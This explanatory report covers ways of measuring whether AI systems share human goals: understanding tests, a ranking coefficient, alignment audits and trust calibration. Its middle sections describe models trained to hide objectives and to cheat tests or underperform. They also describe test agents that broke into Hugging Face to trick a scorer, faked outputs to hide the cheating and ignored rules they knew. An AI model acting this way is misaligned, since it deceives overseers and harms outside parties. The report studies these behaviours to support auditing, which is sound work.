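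- **Free response.** People describe in their own words which factors the system considers and how important each is.
- **Feature selection.** They pick the relevant factors from a list that includes irrelevant ones, and give each a weight.
- **Preferences.** They choose the best of several courses of action by the system's standard.
- **Best demonstration.** They show what they think the system would ideally do.

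To score the first two, the researcher lists the features and the pairwise comparisons of their weights, such as "risk counts for more than time". The score is the number of entries that appear in both the person's list and the system's, divided by the number that appear in either. The preference score is the share of correct answers. For a demonstration, the score is

1 − (R\* − R) ÷ R\*

where R\* is the highest reward available under the system's reward function and R is the reward for what the person did.

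Suppose the driver wrongly believes that the four-minute system uses the crew's own rate of ten minutes. She would do well on these tests:

| Assessment | Driver's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Free response | The system considers time and risk, and a point of risk counts for more than a minute | 1.00 |
| Feature selection | Picks time and risk, and gives them weights of 1 and 10 | 1.00 |
| Preferences | Right about a six-minute detour that avoids two points of risk, wrong about the flooded night | 0.50 |
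| Best demonstration | Takes the ridge road on the flooded night | 0.84 |

Sanneman and Shah's overall measure adds the four scores, so the driver gets 3.34 out of 4, even though she has misjudged the one number where a mistake could put her in the water. The two tests about features don't detect her mistake because they record only the order of the weights, which she has right. The 0.84 also depends on a small correction to the formula, dividing by 32 instead of −32, because all rewards in this example are negative. The best total is −32 and the ridge road's is −37, so the uncorrected formula would give her 1.16, which is higher than a perfect score of 1.

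For a rescue crew, the preference test is the most useful of the four if the examiner chooses questions where the candidate rates lead to different answers. Sanneman and Shah planned to choose the most informative questions automatically. They also planned to report the tests of features and tests of behaviour separately, which would show that the driver's mistake is in predicting behaviour.

For a thesis, Sanneman tested four metrics of "reward alignment" in an experiment with people. A factor analysis found two components. *Feature alignment* is how similar a person's features and weights are to the agent's, and *policy alignment* is how similar their choices are for a given reward function. These components broadly match the distinction Sanneman and Shah had drawn before the experiment.

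*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the field, interprets the two components as representing the right values and ranking them acceptably. Sanneman's distinction is slightly different because it counts the weights, which set the priorities, under feature alignment. The ambulance crew's four-minute system therefore has the right values in the wrong proportion on the review's reading, but already has imperfect feature alignment on Sanneman's definition.

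Showing that the crew and the system agree requires comparing the system's reward function with what the crew wants, because they could disagree even with a perfect score on an understanding test.

### Comparing a reward function with a person's preferences

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, offer a way to make this comparison when people cannot write down a reward function of their own. A person ranks some *trajectories*, which are sequences of situations and actions, such as complete journeys. The reward function ranks the same trajectories by their total reward. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree, using a version of the Kendall correlation from the Scout Exploration Game that allows for ties:

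σ = (P − Q) ÷ √[(P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)]

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs that only the reward function ranks as equal, and Y₀ is the number that only the person ranks as equal. The result again lies between −1 and 1.

Take four routes on the flooded night, with costs in minutes at the crew's rate of ten and the system's rate of four:

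| Route | Travel time | Risk | Crew's cost (rank) | System's cost (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge road | 35 min | 0.5% | 40 (1st) | 37 (2nd, tied) |
| Valley road | 33 min | 1% | 43 (2nd) | 37 (2nd, tied) |
| Underpass | 20 min | 3% | 50 (3rd) | 32 (1st) |
| Quarry road | 41 min | 1% | 51 (4th) | 45 (4th) |

Four routes make six pairs. The crew and the system both rank the ridge road, the valley road and the underpass above the quarry road, so P is 3. They disagree about how the underpass compares with the ridge road and with the valley road, so Q is 2. The system ranks the ridge and valley roads equally but the crew does not, so X₀ is 1 and Y₀ is 0. The coefficient is (3 − 2) ÷ √(6 × 5), or about 0.18.

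The crew only has to supply the ranking, not state its rate of ten minutes. Earlier ways of measuring the distance between reward functions required a correct reward function for comparison, which designers usually lack. The coefficient also measures the degree of alignment, whereas value alignment verification, as Brown and colleagues define it, gives a pass or a fail based on the agent's best behaviour. Muslimani and colleagues argue that this is too narrow for a system that learns on the job, because its users also have to live with its mediocre behaviour while it learns.

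They also show that some unimportant differences between reward functions don't affect the coefficient. Designers often add small bonuses to a reward function to speed up learning. In *potential-based shaping*, each situation *s* gets a number Φ(s), and each step from *s* to the next situation *s*′ earns an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount factor. Over an endless journey, the discounted extras add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting point, because each step's gain cancels the next step's loss. Journeys that start in the same place all change by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change the ranking either.

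The method can compare plans with uncertain outcomes as well as single journeys. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a self-driving car earns 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A plan with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash averages 4 points (9 − 5), so this reward function ranks it above staying parked. Most passengers would presumably rather stay parked. Comparing their preference with the reward function's ranking would show that the penalty for a crash is too small, which they might not have noticed from the number −50 alone.

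In one study, 11 people who work with reinforcement learning chose between reward functions for a simulated task in which designers are known to make mistakes. With the coefficient available, they were 41% more successful at choosing reward functions that led to good performance and reported less mental workload, and nine of the 11 (82%) preferred having it. The differences were statistically significant, but the sample was small and all the participants were specialists.

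The ambulance example shows how much the coefficient depends on which trajectories people rank. Suppose a fifth route is added that takes 70 minutes with a 2% risk. The crew and the system both put it last, so they agree on four more pairs, and the coefficient rises from 0.18 to 0.53. The system hasn't changed and would still drive into the underpass. Anyone could inflate the score by including plenty of routes that nobody would take. A trustworthy score would require the crew, or someone else without a stake in the result, to choose the routes.

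The coefficient is also sensitive to inconsistent answers when there are few trajectories. The crew only slightly prefers the underpass to the quarry road, by 50 to 51. If the crew reversed that one judgement on another day, the coefficient would change from 0.18 to −0.18. Like the measure in the scouts' game, the coefficient doesn't measure the size of a disagreement.

Its most basic limitation is that it examines the designers' formula rather than the finished system's objective. A language model sold as a teammate usually comes with no such formula.

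### Do the measures agree?

Questionnaire results do not seem to match comparisons of objectives closely, although the evidence is indirect. Hanabi players rated their partners very differently even though all of them were playing for the same score. In the Scout Exploration Game, people who received explanations understood the robots' values better but did not trust them more. In the Michigan experiments, people trusted a robot more when it adopted their priorities, but their team did not perform significantly better by those priorities. Each result could have its own explanation, and none of these studies compared a validated scale of perceived alignment with a measure of the system's objective.

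Measures of perceived and actual alignment should disagree somewhat, because people can be wrong about whether an AI shares their goals. A good measure of perceived alignment should give a high score when people confidently but wrongly believe that it does. A score that changes for reasons unrelated to beliefs about goals, such as the system's competence or manner, would count against the measure. Validation therefore requires an experiment that varies the system's competence and objectives separately.

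Researchers could build four versions of the planners' system that combine a rate of four or ten minutes with good or bad flood forecasts. People would see each version's forecasts next to the actual water levels, and its choices on several nights when the two rates lead to different routes. They would need the forecasts to tell a reckless system from one that underestimates risk. If a scale measures beliefs about goals, the four-minute versions should score lower on it, and poor forecasts alone should make little difference.

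One of the chatbots in Attig and colleagues' second study corrected the errors in a text, as the user wanted, but also simplified the text, which the user did not want. It was competent at the task but also pursued something else. Comparing it with a chatbot that shared the user's goal but missed some of the errors would help show whether people's ratings reflect goals or skill.

Researchers also need to find out whether scores predict what people do. Attig and colleagues have not yet linked their scales to performance, and suggest checking them against error rates and how often people override a system's advice. In the Moment, a programme on medical triage run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, aimed to develop an objective score that predicts whether people will trust an algorithm. It planned to describe medical decision-makers by a few measurable attributes and score how closely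 the algorithm's decisions aligned with a particular person's. A score that predicted trust would capture something people care about, but they might still be wrong to hand over decisions, since people also trust systems that merely agree with them.

Any of these measures may stop working once developers train systems to score well on it. Hegemann and colleagues suggest using their scale as a training signal, but warn that a system might learn to appear understanding instead of understanding its users. They recommend combining the scale with measures of behaviour that don't depend on the user's impression, and revalidating it for systems trained on it. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient needs similar care because *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends its use from tuning reward functions to learning them. If a system learned from the crew's ranking of the four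 routes, its score on those routes would be little evidence that it shared the crew's goals, and the crew would have to rank new routes to check.

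## What can audits and examination of a model's internals add?

Two AI systems can make the same choice every time and still work differently inside. The crew could watch the four-minute system for years and not be able to distinguish it from one that uses the crew's own rate but underestimates every risk by 60%. An engineer could tell them apart by opening the two programs and reading two numbers.

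An *alignment audit* is a structured investigation of a trained model's objectives. Auditors may question the model and examine its internal workings, its training data and records of its use.

If the engineer finds a 4 in the program, the number could be left over from an old version and no longer affect anything. The engineer can check whether it does by changing it to 10 and running the flooded night's forecast again. If the assignment switches to the ridge road, the number affects the decision. Another part of the program, such as a rule that ignores risk whenever a child is trapped, could still override it on other nights, so the engineer also has to check what else can change the route.

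This is harder in a language model, which has no labelled variables. It represents information in patterns of numbers called *activations*. A *sparse autoencoder* breaks these patterns down into features that people can often interpret, which can suggest what the model represents. *Steering* adds a pattern to the activations while the model runs. If the output changes, the pattern can influence what the model does, much as changing the 4 to a 10 would. Auditors would have to understand much of the rest of the network to show that nothing else overrides the pattern.

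### A model with a concealed objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested whether auditors could find an objective that a model had learned to conceal. Developers often train language models with *reward models*, which score answers and have biases that a language model can exploit. The researchers trained a model on documents describing such biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of the biases, and it also exploited others that appeared only in the documents. This suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores instead of a few separate habits. Further training taught it not to reveal this aim.

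Four teams investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had done to it. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found its hidden objective. They used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts that got around the model's concealment. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the objective.

The experiment is better evidence for the value of access than for the value of interpretability, because the successful teams had the training data as well as the model's internals. Documents about the biases of reward models are a strong clue for anyone who can search for them. The experiment had only four teams, but another game also suggests that access matters. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that auditors in a 2025 study who could only prompt the models failed to identify those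 that deliberately underperformed.

### Automated audits

Human teams are scarce, and they cannot repeat a game once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built an AI agent and 56 models for it to investigate. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers trained in each behaviour in two ways, using either documents that described it or sample conversations that showed it. They also trained the models not to confess, using two methods.

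The investigating agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the researchers counted a success if any of them was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. These are some of the results:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Hidden behaviour found |
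|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Transcripts from a standard set of automated tests | 30.9% |
| Supplying the first words of the model's answer, with many varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's message, with many varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with many varied prompts | 58.0% |

None of the three best tools examined the model's internals. They worked well because a second language model wrote the varied prompts. When the agent used the same techniques without that help, it did no better than with chat alone.

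Tools that examined or changed a model's activations raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, which penalised confessions directly, these tools made the agent slightly less successful. The hardest models had the stronger training and had learned their behaviour from conversations. Average success on them was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

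Internal evidence was most useful as a lead for further questioning. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific legislation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 of 16 with an *activation oracle*, a model that describes activations in words. The autoencoder showed features related to AI governance, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias appeared.

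But a lead helps only if the investigator follows it up. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. The autoencoder showed features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about code and missed the cheating.

The percentages are detection rates, and the benchmark doesn't measure false alarms, since every model had something to hide and the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. False alarms are a concern because models steered towards honesty often confessed to misalignment they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating it.

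It is hard to say whether these detection rates overstate or understate how well audits would work on real systems. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that implanted behaviours may be easier to find than misalignment that develops more diffusely during training. But they also expect more capable agents to use the tools better, and Haiku 4.5 is a small model. Many of the 14 behaviours are also habits, such as becoming more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, and finding a habit does not reveal the objective behind it, if there is one.

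### What a clean audit is worth

An audit can find misalignment but, as sceptics point out, can never prove its absence, because the auditor may have looked in the wrong place. An audit that finds nothing is still evidence against misalignment. How strong that evidence is depends on how likely the audit was to find a problem if there was one, which is called the audit's *sensitivity*.

Suppose a crew is 80% confident that a system is aligned, and suppose aligned systems always get a clean result. An audit that detects 58% of misaligned systems, like the best tool in AuditBench, would miss the other 42%. By Bayes' rule, a clean result should raise the crew's confidence to 0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.42), or about 90%. If the audit detects only 22%, as on the hardest models, the crew's confidence should rise only to 84%.

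If audits each catch 58% of misaligned systems and their mistakes are independent, three clean audits would raise the crew's confidence to 98%. The mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, because a model that hides its objective from one auditor may hide it from others. If a quarter of misaligned systems could get past every available method, no number of clean audits should raise the crew's confidence above 94%.

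When an audit does find something, it may be a false alarm. If the audit also flagged 10% of aligned systems, a system it flagged once would still have a 41% chance of being aligned. The crew should then ask for confirming evidence before scrapping the system.

The sceptic's better objection is that researchers know how sensitive their methods are only for problems they planted themselves. A model that became misaligned unintentionally may resemble none of these test cases. The crew should therefore treat measured sensitivity as a rough guide and give more weight to results on the models whose planted problems were hardest to find. A clean audit is still some evidence that a model shares the crew's goals, but weaker evidence than a developer's announcement might suggest.

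### How developers state their conclusions

Developers usually publish their own assessment of a model in a *system card*, which describes the model and the tests they ran on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 bases its conclusion about alignment partly on a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had assessed as posing "very low alignment risk". Anthropic found that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new concerning alignment properties.

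This argument is reasonable, but any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5. The conclusion is also about risk, which depends on a model's abilities as well as its objective. A model with a bad objective could pose little risk if it lacked the ability to act on it, so a low risk rating does not show that the model shares anyone's goals.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique of an earlier card, praises the card as thorough and honest about its limits but finds some of its verdicts too confident. Its concerns include reasoning that a model never writes down and tests that the model may recognise as tests. Another is that most of the models Anthropic used as evaluators came from the same family as Opus 4.8. Their agreement may only reflect shared assumptions, so the crew should not count their verdicts as independent audits. These concerns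 do not show that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

Outsiders can repeat some published tests on a released model, but they can check claims about its weights, its training or its behaviour inside the company only if the developer gives them access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed several of the company's risk reports over the preceding year.

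### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

Investigators can learn a good deal about AI agents' aims when they have unusually full records. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks, many of which were impossible to complete in the intended way. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and roughly 700 of these took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

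METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, learned in six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw written reasoning. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

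METR concluded that the agents in the attack mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's early account, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarised it, described an attempt to steal answers. An AI analyst labelled the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack around its busiest hour, and found that 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 wanted to help the other agents. An agent could have more than one reason, so the small gap between 97 and 89 does not show which mattered most. METR's conclusion is more convincing because the investigators also traced how the attack grew out of earlier projects to fool the scorer.

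The records also explained behaviour that would have been baffling from the outside. Within hours, the agents had worked out the answers the test would accept and could have submitted them for a perfect score. They didn't, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. They cared a great deal about passing but were mistaken about what it took, and an observer who saw only their actions might have thought they didn't care. Reading their reasoning made it possible to tell the goal from the mistake, just as reading two numbers would make it possible to tell the two rescue systems apart.

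Some agents also appeared to make sacrifices by risking their own tasks in experiments that helped the others. One of them thought it had little to lose, because it had already seen an answer and believed this had ruined its chances. It reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The agents had also recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assigned tasks, so they represented the rule, but it did not control what they did.

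The investigators had to treat the records with some suspicion because more than 7% of the transcripts contained false outputs that agents had deliberately produced while testing ways to hide their cheating. All of those that METR found were small and obvious, but it could not rule out more convincing ones. Greenblatt's short summary of the same title (2026) adds that the agents were mostly trying to deceive the scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

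There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. These AI analysts made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. METR noticed no lies in their work but was not confident that it would have caught any.

The investigators also could not query the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They could read the reasons that agents gave, but they could not change one detail of the situation to see whether an agent still joined the attack. The agreed scope left out how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. METR had raised both questions in July, shortly before the investigation began, when it called on companies to log such incidents and look into the motives behind the most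 serious ones, ideally with independent researchers doing the work.

### Relying on other people's inspections

Like most people who work with AI systems, a rescue crew cannot read a model's activations or spend six days at OpenAI, so it has to rely on testimony from someone who has done so. A favourable report is evidence of alignment only if the auditor would probably have reported something else about a misaligned system.

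An auditor needs enough access to find a problem and enough independence to tell the crew about it. Suppose an audit would detect a real problem 58% of the time, but the auditor publishes only half of its bad findings. If the crew hears of no problem, its confidence in the AI should rise from 80% to 85%, instead of the 90% that would be justified if the auditor published every bad finding. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that researchers and evaluators had worried that companies could influence evaluations by restricting publication or controlling access.

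METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report. METR stated that, apart from omissions noted in the report, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. It also acknowledged considering whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and said this influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, and its openness about this pressure helps readers judge the report.

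Since then, developers have started to let outside evaluators work inside their companies for longer periods. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and tools similar to those its own risk assessors use. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic staff may talk to the METR employees as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in a few predefined categories. METR may state publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

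Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, carries out narrower reviews for Anthropic and needs its approval to publish. The concern with the consultancy Accenture is its commercial ties to Anthropic, which pays for its evaluation work and already runs a joint business group with it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which evaluators argued against such ties. Anthropic itself lists independence among the things evaluators need. Accenture may still do careful work, but a reader has less reason to assume it would publish something damaging.

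Anthropic compares its programme to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is generous, because Anthropic invites its evaluators, while a bank cannot choose its regulator.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a similar pilot in November with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. METR is assessing alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which made the sparse autoencoders used in AuditBench, is analysing models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research is examining whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception and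 similar behaviour.

The main complaint is that this falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She argues that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot and the choice of evaluators but agrees that it does not meet Altman's commitment.

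Access during development matters because some problems appear long before a model is released. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because it happened much earlier. Apollo does embedded evaluation, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the timing supports it. The main model in the attack was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

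Embedded evaluators have almost no track record yet. Even a long record of clean reports would be hard to interpret, because nobody would know how many problems the evaluators had missed. Developers could measure how often evaluators miss problems by occasionally giving them a model with an implanted behaviour, without telling them which model it is. They could also include models with nothing implanted, to measure false alarms.

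### Safety cases

Evaluators' findings are easier to use if the developer has stated exactly which claims they are meant to support. A *safety case* does this with a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, including evidence for each step. Similarly, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims.

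The four questions in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) show how such claims depend on each other. Its team of six will spend four months at OpenAI asking whether training encourages models to subvert control over themselves or their successors, whether tests can bring out this behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. If that reasoning would not be detectable, finding no subversion in internal use is much weaker evidence that there wasn't any. Apollo has secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should be able to tell which questions it answered and which it could not examine.

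A safety case for the planners' system could be short. It would claim that the system counts a point of risk as ten minutes, that its flood forecasts are accurate, that nothing else in the program overrides the resulting choice, and that the version on duty is the one the engineers inspected. The crew could check the forecasts against the river gauge and test the rate by trying a few routes on which a different rate would change the choice. The crew would have to take an engineer's word for the other two claims.

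## How should a team match its trust to the evidence?

The rescue crew has to decide whether to follow the next assignment before anyone can prove what the planners' system values. *Trust calibration* means matching trust to how trustworthy a system is. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities *overtrust*. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Trust can also fall short of a system's capabilities, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers. Lee and See call this distrust, but "undertrust" is clearer, since other researchers use "distrust" to mean active suspicion.

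A crew's trust can be right on average but wrong on a particular night. Lee and See therefore add *resolution*, which is how much trust changes when a system's capability changes, and *specificity*, which is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. A crew whose trust has low specificity might trust the system to choose routes because its flood forecasts have been accurate, or follow it as readily on a flooded night as on a dry one.

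### Competence and purpose

Lee and See say people base their trust on three kinds of information. *Performance* is what the system does and how reliably, *process* is how it works, and *purpose* is why its designers built it. They link purpose to benevolence in trust between people, which includes whether a partner has a motive to lie. But a trained system's objective may differ from what its designers intended.

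A displayed accuracy figure measures only performance. Suppose the planners' system displays 99% accuracy for its flood forecasts, and the crew is 80% confident that the system has the right priorities. If the two are independent, the probability that both the forecast and the priorities are right is 0.99 × 0.80, or about 79%, and perfect forecasts would raise it only to 80%.

The two kinds of failure also follow different patterns. If a system's forecasts fail at random 5% of the time, they will fail on about five nights in a hundred. If there is a 5% chance that the system has the wrong priorities, it will probably never fail in this way, but if its priorities are wrong, it may fail every night they matter.

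People find it hard to tell a reliable AI adviser from an unreliable one. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues had 123 students discuss five reasoning questions with an adviser running on the language model GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the researchers told the adviser to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The students learned the right answer after each conversation.

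Students whose adviser was always wrong noticed its errors, rating how often it was wrong at 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.0 among students whose adviser had been right. But they rated honest mistakes (5.7) and deliberate misleading (5.9) about equally likely as explanations. The model was following instructions to mislead them. Their answers were reasonable, since they had no way to find out more. But a team in the same position would not know whether to ask for a better model or a different objective.

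### When to delegate

How confident a team needs to be depends on what it could gain and lose. Suppose that letting the system assign the ambulance gains 1 if the system is aligned, compared with leaving the job to a human planner, and loses 9 if it is not. If *p* is the probability that the system is aligned, delegating is worth, on average,

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 9

Delegating has a positive expected value only if *p*, the crew's confidence that the AI shares its goals, is greater than 0.9. In general, the threshold is the possible loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain. A crew that is 80% confident should not delegate, and the vague message about safety that raised its confidence to 81% should not change that decision. A clean result from an audit that catches 58% of misaligned systems would raise the crew's confidence just past the threshold, while a clean result from one that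 catches 22% would not.

The crew can also change what it stands to lose. Suppose the ambulance can turn back at the water's edge, so that a bad assignment costs 2 instead of 9. Or suppose a planner reviews every assignment, at a cost of 0.2 each time, and vetoes 80% of the bad ones:

| Arrangement | Result if aligned | Average result if misaligned | Delegate if confidence exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
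| Full delegation | +1.0 | −9.0 | 90% |
| Planner can veto | +0.8 | −2.0 | 71% |
| Ambulance can turn back | +1.0 | −2.0 | 67% |
| Both safeguards | +0.8 | −0.6 | 43% |

With either safeguard, a crew that is 80% confident the system shares its goals can still use it. The veto is enough only if the planner can recognise a bad assignment and doesn't just approve what the system recommends. Good behaviour under review doesn't justify ending the review, because the system may behave well only while it is being checked.

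The rule so far assumes that a misaligned system does harm every time. But on a dry day, the four-minute system makes the same choice as the crew and earns the same gain. If only half of the occasions are divergent and the crew cannot tell which, the threshold for full delegation falls from 90% to 80%. If one in five is divergent, it falls to 50%, and below one in ten, delegating has a positive average gain even if the crew is sure the system is misaligned. Since the crew can usually tell a wet night from a dry one, it should apply the 90% threshold on wet nights and a lower one on dry nights. It may also want a margin above 90%, because a gain on average does not protect the people in the vehicle on a particular night.

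### Do confidence displays help?

Designers have mostly tried to improve calibration by showing how confident a system is in each case. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested this with 30 instructor pilots in a flight simulator, where an automated aid helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the others saw continual updates on its confidence. Over 28 approaches each, the pilots who saw updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response wasn't working.

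Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, got a less encouraging result. They asked 72 people recruited online to predict from 1994 US census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each person made 40 predictions and could replace any of them with the AI system's. Some saw the system's confidence, stated as how many times out of ten it was right about similar individuals.

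The researchers measured trust by what people did. The *agreement percentage* is the share of final answers that match the system's. The *switch percentage* is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopted the system's answer. Someone who agrees with the system from the start on 30 of 40 cases, and switches on 4 of the other 10, has an agreement percentage of 85% but a switch percentage of 40%. The switch percentage is the stricter measure, because people may agree with a system without trusting it.

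People who saw the system's confidence switched to its answer more often when it was above 80%, while people who didn't see it switched about equally often at every level. The display improved calibration, but it did not make people's final answers significantly more accurate. In a follow-up, nine people saw how much each fact about a person had contributed to the prediction. How often they switched hardly varied with the system's confidence, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

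### Why better calibration may not improve the result

Zhang and colleagues think accuracy stayed the same because the cases that were hard for the system were also hard for people. When the system showed low confidence, people had reason not to follow it, but their own answers were no better than the system's.

Suppose a person and a system are each right on 80 of 100 cases, and each case has only two possible answers. If they are wrong on the same 20, knowing exactly when to trust the system cannot raise the team's score above 80. If their errors are independent, at least one of them is right on 96 cases, so a person who always knew whom to believe could score 96.

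The National Academies committee cites these results in arguing that calibration alone does not secure better performance, and that calibration doesn't matter if the person and the system do well and badly on the same cases. It also cites the pilot study among the conflicting findings, although performance improved in that study. The committee adds that relying on a system that is worse than a person can sometimes make sense, because it frees the person for more important work. An ambulance navigator might accept slightly slower routes from the system on a dry day to listen for calls from victims.

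The same problem can affect judgements about goals. If a crew's priorities have drifted towards the system's, the crew will approve the system's bad assignments, and no display of the system's confidence will reveal this.

### Experiments with language models

Language models make calibration harder because they can argue for their answers. Jones and colleagues repeated their experiment without telling students the right answers, then ran a third experiment that assigned feedback at random and ended with a question that the student had answered correctly and confidently. The adviser always argued against the student's answer to the last question. The table shows how often students who had talked with an adviser adopted its answer to that question:

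| Last question | Feedback on earlier questions | Adviser had been right every time | Adviser had been wrong every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student was unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Student was unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Student was confident and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Student was confident and right | No | 38% | 48% |

When students received feedback, they relied much less on an adviser that had misled them. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no significant difference to how much they relied on it. Trust generally started high and fell when the adviser turned out to be wrong.

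The third row shows the risk of relying on a good record. After giving four correct answers, the adviser talked 67% of students out of a right answer they had been confident in. These students had sensibly matched their trust to the adviser's performance, which left them vulnerable when its task changed from helping them to misleading them.

A rescue crew would also get worse feedback than the students did. The underpass carries a 3% risk on the flooded night, so the crew would usually see the ambulance make a fast, successful trip, even though the assignment was wrong by the crew's own standard. The crew has to compare the routes' forecast risks and travel times, not just check whether the vehicle came back, to get feedback on priorities.

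Labels on a chatbot's answers seem to have little effect on people's trust. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults a chatbot's answer to a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Some answers came with sources or a statement of confidence. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of answers labelled high confidence at 3.77 and those labelled low confidence at 3.62. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of label no longer affected their trust. Their trust rose by 0.45 points on average if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong.

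The researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right, and each person saw only one answer. The experiment therefore shows how people first react to a label, but doesn't test whether they could learn to use an accurate one. In the researchers' earlier interviews with eight participants, some took a confidence figure to mean the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to mean the share of the answer that was right, or how closely the answer followed its source.

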